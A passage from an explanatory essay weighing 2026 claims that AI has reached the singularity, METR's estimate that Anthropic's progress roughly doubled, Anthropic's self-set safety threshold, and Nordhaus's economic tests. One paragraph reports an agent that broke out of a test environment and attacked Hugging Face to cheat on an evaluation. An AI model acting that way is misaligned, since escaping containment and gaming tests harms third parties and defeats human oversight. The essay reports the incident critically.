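Li and colleagues' observer needed months of data to tell acceleration from steady growth. Some heads of AI companies have announced the singularity without such a test, and they don't always mean the same thing by it. METR's assessment inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 provides better evidence, finding that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier pace.

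### What Altman and Musk have announced

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get back out, and the singularity lies further in. Read literally, Altman meant that superintelligence had become unavoidable but had not yet arrived, and he went on to call it only "close". The event horizon school uses the same image for a barrier to prediction rather than a point of no return.

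Programming played a small part in Altman's argument. He thought AI agents had changed coding for good, but he based his claim of a takeoff on AI's help to researchers in general. He called this help a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code without human help. Fortune (2025) nevertheless took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That claim is much easier to defend, since any AI help with AI research would count under the weakest definition of self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke that summer of "glimpses" of the company's systems improving themselves (prinz, 2026, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*).

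Elon Musk has used the word "singularity" more often and less consistently. LaPresse (2026) reported a January podcast in which he said we had entered the singularity, a "point of no return" at which AI surpasses human intelligence and leads to extraordinary abundance. He attributed AI's growth to better algorithms, chips and data. Later that month, AI agents began posting to one another on the social network Moltbook, and on 31 January Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). He added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which suggests a process that could last for centuries.

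In July both Altman and Musk said that we were in the singularity. Fortune (2026) connected Altman's remark with an incident the previous week, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to try to cheat on an evaluation. Musk was replying to a post about recent advances that mentioned the same incident. The incident was alarming, but it fits the older meanings of "singularity" poorly. The agent was apparently still pursuing a goal people had given it, a good test result, by a method nobody wanted.

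| Date | Speaker | Claim | Apparent meaning | Part played by automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Past the event horizon | Superintelligence is now unavoidable | One sign of change among several |
| Early January 2026 | Musk | We have entered it | AI irreversibly overtakes people and brings abundance | None, though better algorithms are one cause |
| Late January 2026 | Musk | Its very early stages | A long growth in human power | None |
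| July 2026 | Altman and Musk | We are in it | Undefined | None |

None of these statements makes automated programming the threshold. The July claims were premature by Vinge's definition, since four months later no model that Epoch AI tested met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts there will ever be one decisive moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others. Marcus also rules out such a moment this decade, but the argument doesn't support that. Uneven progress may mean there is no single date, but the dates for the separate dimensions could all fall within the decade.

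It is harder to check whether AI has passed a point of no return, because that depends partly on what people could still do. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, disclosed in October, is some evidence that a leading company can still slow down.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed its uncertainty and would not have been surprised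 if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady exponential gains in efficiency appear on such an index as a roughly straight line, so a steeper line means a higher growth rate. Since October 2025 the line has been 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

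Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, these models make it hard to explain the change as a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by a return to the old pace of progress. That explanation was possible based on the released models alone.

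METR had reason to find a doubling surprising, because ideas get harder to find and a company would need much faster growth in some input to compensate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. That left AI assistance and other causes such as hiring, which one researcher called probably the biggest factor. METR thought these other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it only 1.2-fold.

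AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it by itself. METR judged that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". So AI was helping people build better AI faster, but it was far from designing its successor without people, which Favaro and Clark require for recursive self-improvement.

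A doubled pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time gain from better tools. In Chan and colleagues' 19-month example, progress reaches twice its starting speed after about nine and a half months, so an observer then would see much the same change as METR did. But progress would also double for a while if agents gave every researcher a one-time boost in productivity and ideas then kept getting harder to find. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much each further improvement adds to research, as in the 15% condition for self-sustaining progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further gains within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got new information.

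Readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous.

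The evidence METR could publish is sensitive to the method. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

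The index also favours tasks that a computer or another AI model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. A model could be improving twice as fast at problems with clear answers but no faster at deciding which experiments a company should run on its chips. However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth of AI's effects in the real world. The index could therefore overstate or understate the acceleration, so the range of 1.3 to 3 is a fairer summary of the evidence than 1.9.

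### The twelvefold gain that staff reported

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees estimated in October that the company's best internal model had raised their productivity about twelvefold on average. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. After its own spring survey on AI use, METR (2026) had warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately about the speed of respondents' work and the value of what they produced, because the two can differ greatly. One Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now test many more. Someone who runs twelve experiments in the time one used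 to take might honestly report a twelvefold gain. But if the other eleven were ideas that hadn't seemed worth two days of coding, the value of the work would have risen much less.

An earlier Anthropic survey had similar problems. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall risk.

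Redwood Research interprets such claims more strictly. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. At twelvefold, each employee would do a year's work every month, including all the thinking, writing and meetings. Anthropic would very probably choose that over keeping its agents, which suggests that its actual gain is less than twelvefold.

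Even a true twelvefold gain could mean only a doubling in the pace of progress. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold gain would double progress, while Anthropic's own estimate implied that it would take a fortyfold gain. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but can't confirm it.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the speed of capability gains. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

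Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about three days longer than at exactly double speed. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was.

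In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

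The answer depends partly on whether the threshold counts all the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. On METR's central figures for October, the total pace had doubled, but AI alone had raised it about 1.8-fold, just short of the threshold. If the total pace had tripled, AI's part would be about 2.6-fold, and if it had risen only 1.3-fold, AI's part would be about 1.24-fold. These estimates vary too widely to show in which month Anthropic crossed the threshold.

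Anthropic has since changed its position. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it first warned investors in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment concluding that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these conclusions can both be true, since the system card's is about a single model and the amendment's is about where Anthropic's research is going.

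Counting expected models makes sense for a warning. Even an ideal observer recognises acceleration late, so a company that waited for proof would also take precautions late. But a threshold that a company can cross based on a forecast can't be used to date an event, and Anthropic's determination doesn't show that AI had doubled the pace by 10 November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, and that letting it do so without people would be dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require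 every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule would set a minimum generation time for AI research, which would rule out a finite-time singularity. It would have more effect as research got faster. The wait would lengthen a six-month round of research by a third to a half, but it would stretch a round that AI had cut to one week to between ten and fourteen weeks. The rule would not limit how much a model could improve in one round, but it would give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

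### The charge of promotion

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the essay as the latest version of a sales pitch that AI companies have used since 2019, in which they call their product dangerous and ask for regulation. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made the news, although index funds were also about to buy them.

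Electrek (2026) makes a similar accusation against Musk. He predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025, moved the date to 2026 when it didn't, and then declared 2026 the year of the singularity. Electrek sees this as an attempt to link Tesla to enthusiasm about AI while its car sales fall for a second year. Others suspect a different commercial motive. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating the leading laboratories would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

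These criticisms are most convincing when "singularity" is left undefined, because a chief executive who says we are in one then takes little risk of being proved wrong by later events. But a commercial motive doesn't make a claim untrue, and the measured acceleration has better support than the slogans. METR takes no payment for its assessments. The best reply to the charge of promotion is METR's finding that Anthropic had told the public too little about the speed of its research, since a company that wanted to impress investors would be expected to exaggerate.

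The reply has limits. Anthropic also had a motive to understate its progress, since crossing its own threshold would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic chose which data METR could see and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR depends on the companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

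### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

National economic statistics don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to use them to judge whether such a singularity is near. He used the term to mean a boundary past which growth in computing and AI sharply accelerates the growth of the whole economy.

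Computing can speed up overall growth if it makes some goods much cheaper and people respond by spending a larger share of their income on them, because the fast-improving part of the economy then comes to dominate. If people instead spend the savings on services that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing care, those services come to dominate. A rising share of spending on information goods would therefore be evidence for the first outcome.

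The other route runs through production. If machines are good enough substitutes for workers, businesses can keep adding machines without running short of labour, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. In a standard economic model,

capital's income / labour's income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labour, c is a constant and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to about 43%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to about 36%, because the extra machines are worth less without people to work with them.

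Nordhaus tested for a rising capital share, accelerating productivity, and a growing stock of capital relative to output. Most of the tests failed on data up to the 2010s. Capital's share had risen, but slowly, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2.1% a year over the long run, which doubles it about every 33 years. The growth rate would have to rise year after year to pass Nordhaus's test, but since the Second World War it has alternately risen and fallen.

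Labour's share of American income has fallen since about 1970, as an economic singularity would require, but this is weak evidence for one. The decline began decades before current AI, and the income that doesn't go to employees includes some taxes and the earnings of self-employed people as well as income from capital. Labour's share can also fall because companies gain the power to charge higher prices, even if no machine replaces anyone. Without faster productivity growth, a falling labour share is better evidence of a change in who receives income than of a coming explosion in output.

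Cunningham and colleagues found that AI's measured contribution to the wider economy was still small, which is evidence against Musk's early January claim if he meant that the age of abundance had already begun. National figures are much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion has begun inside AI companies, because those companies employ very few people. If 5,000 researchers who each produced ten times as much as the average American worker became twelve times as productive, total output in a workforce of 150 million would rise by less than 0.4%.
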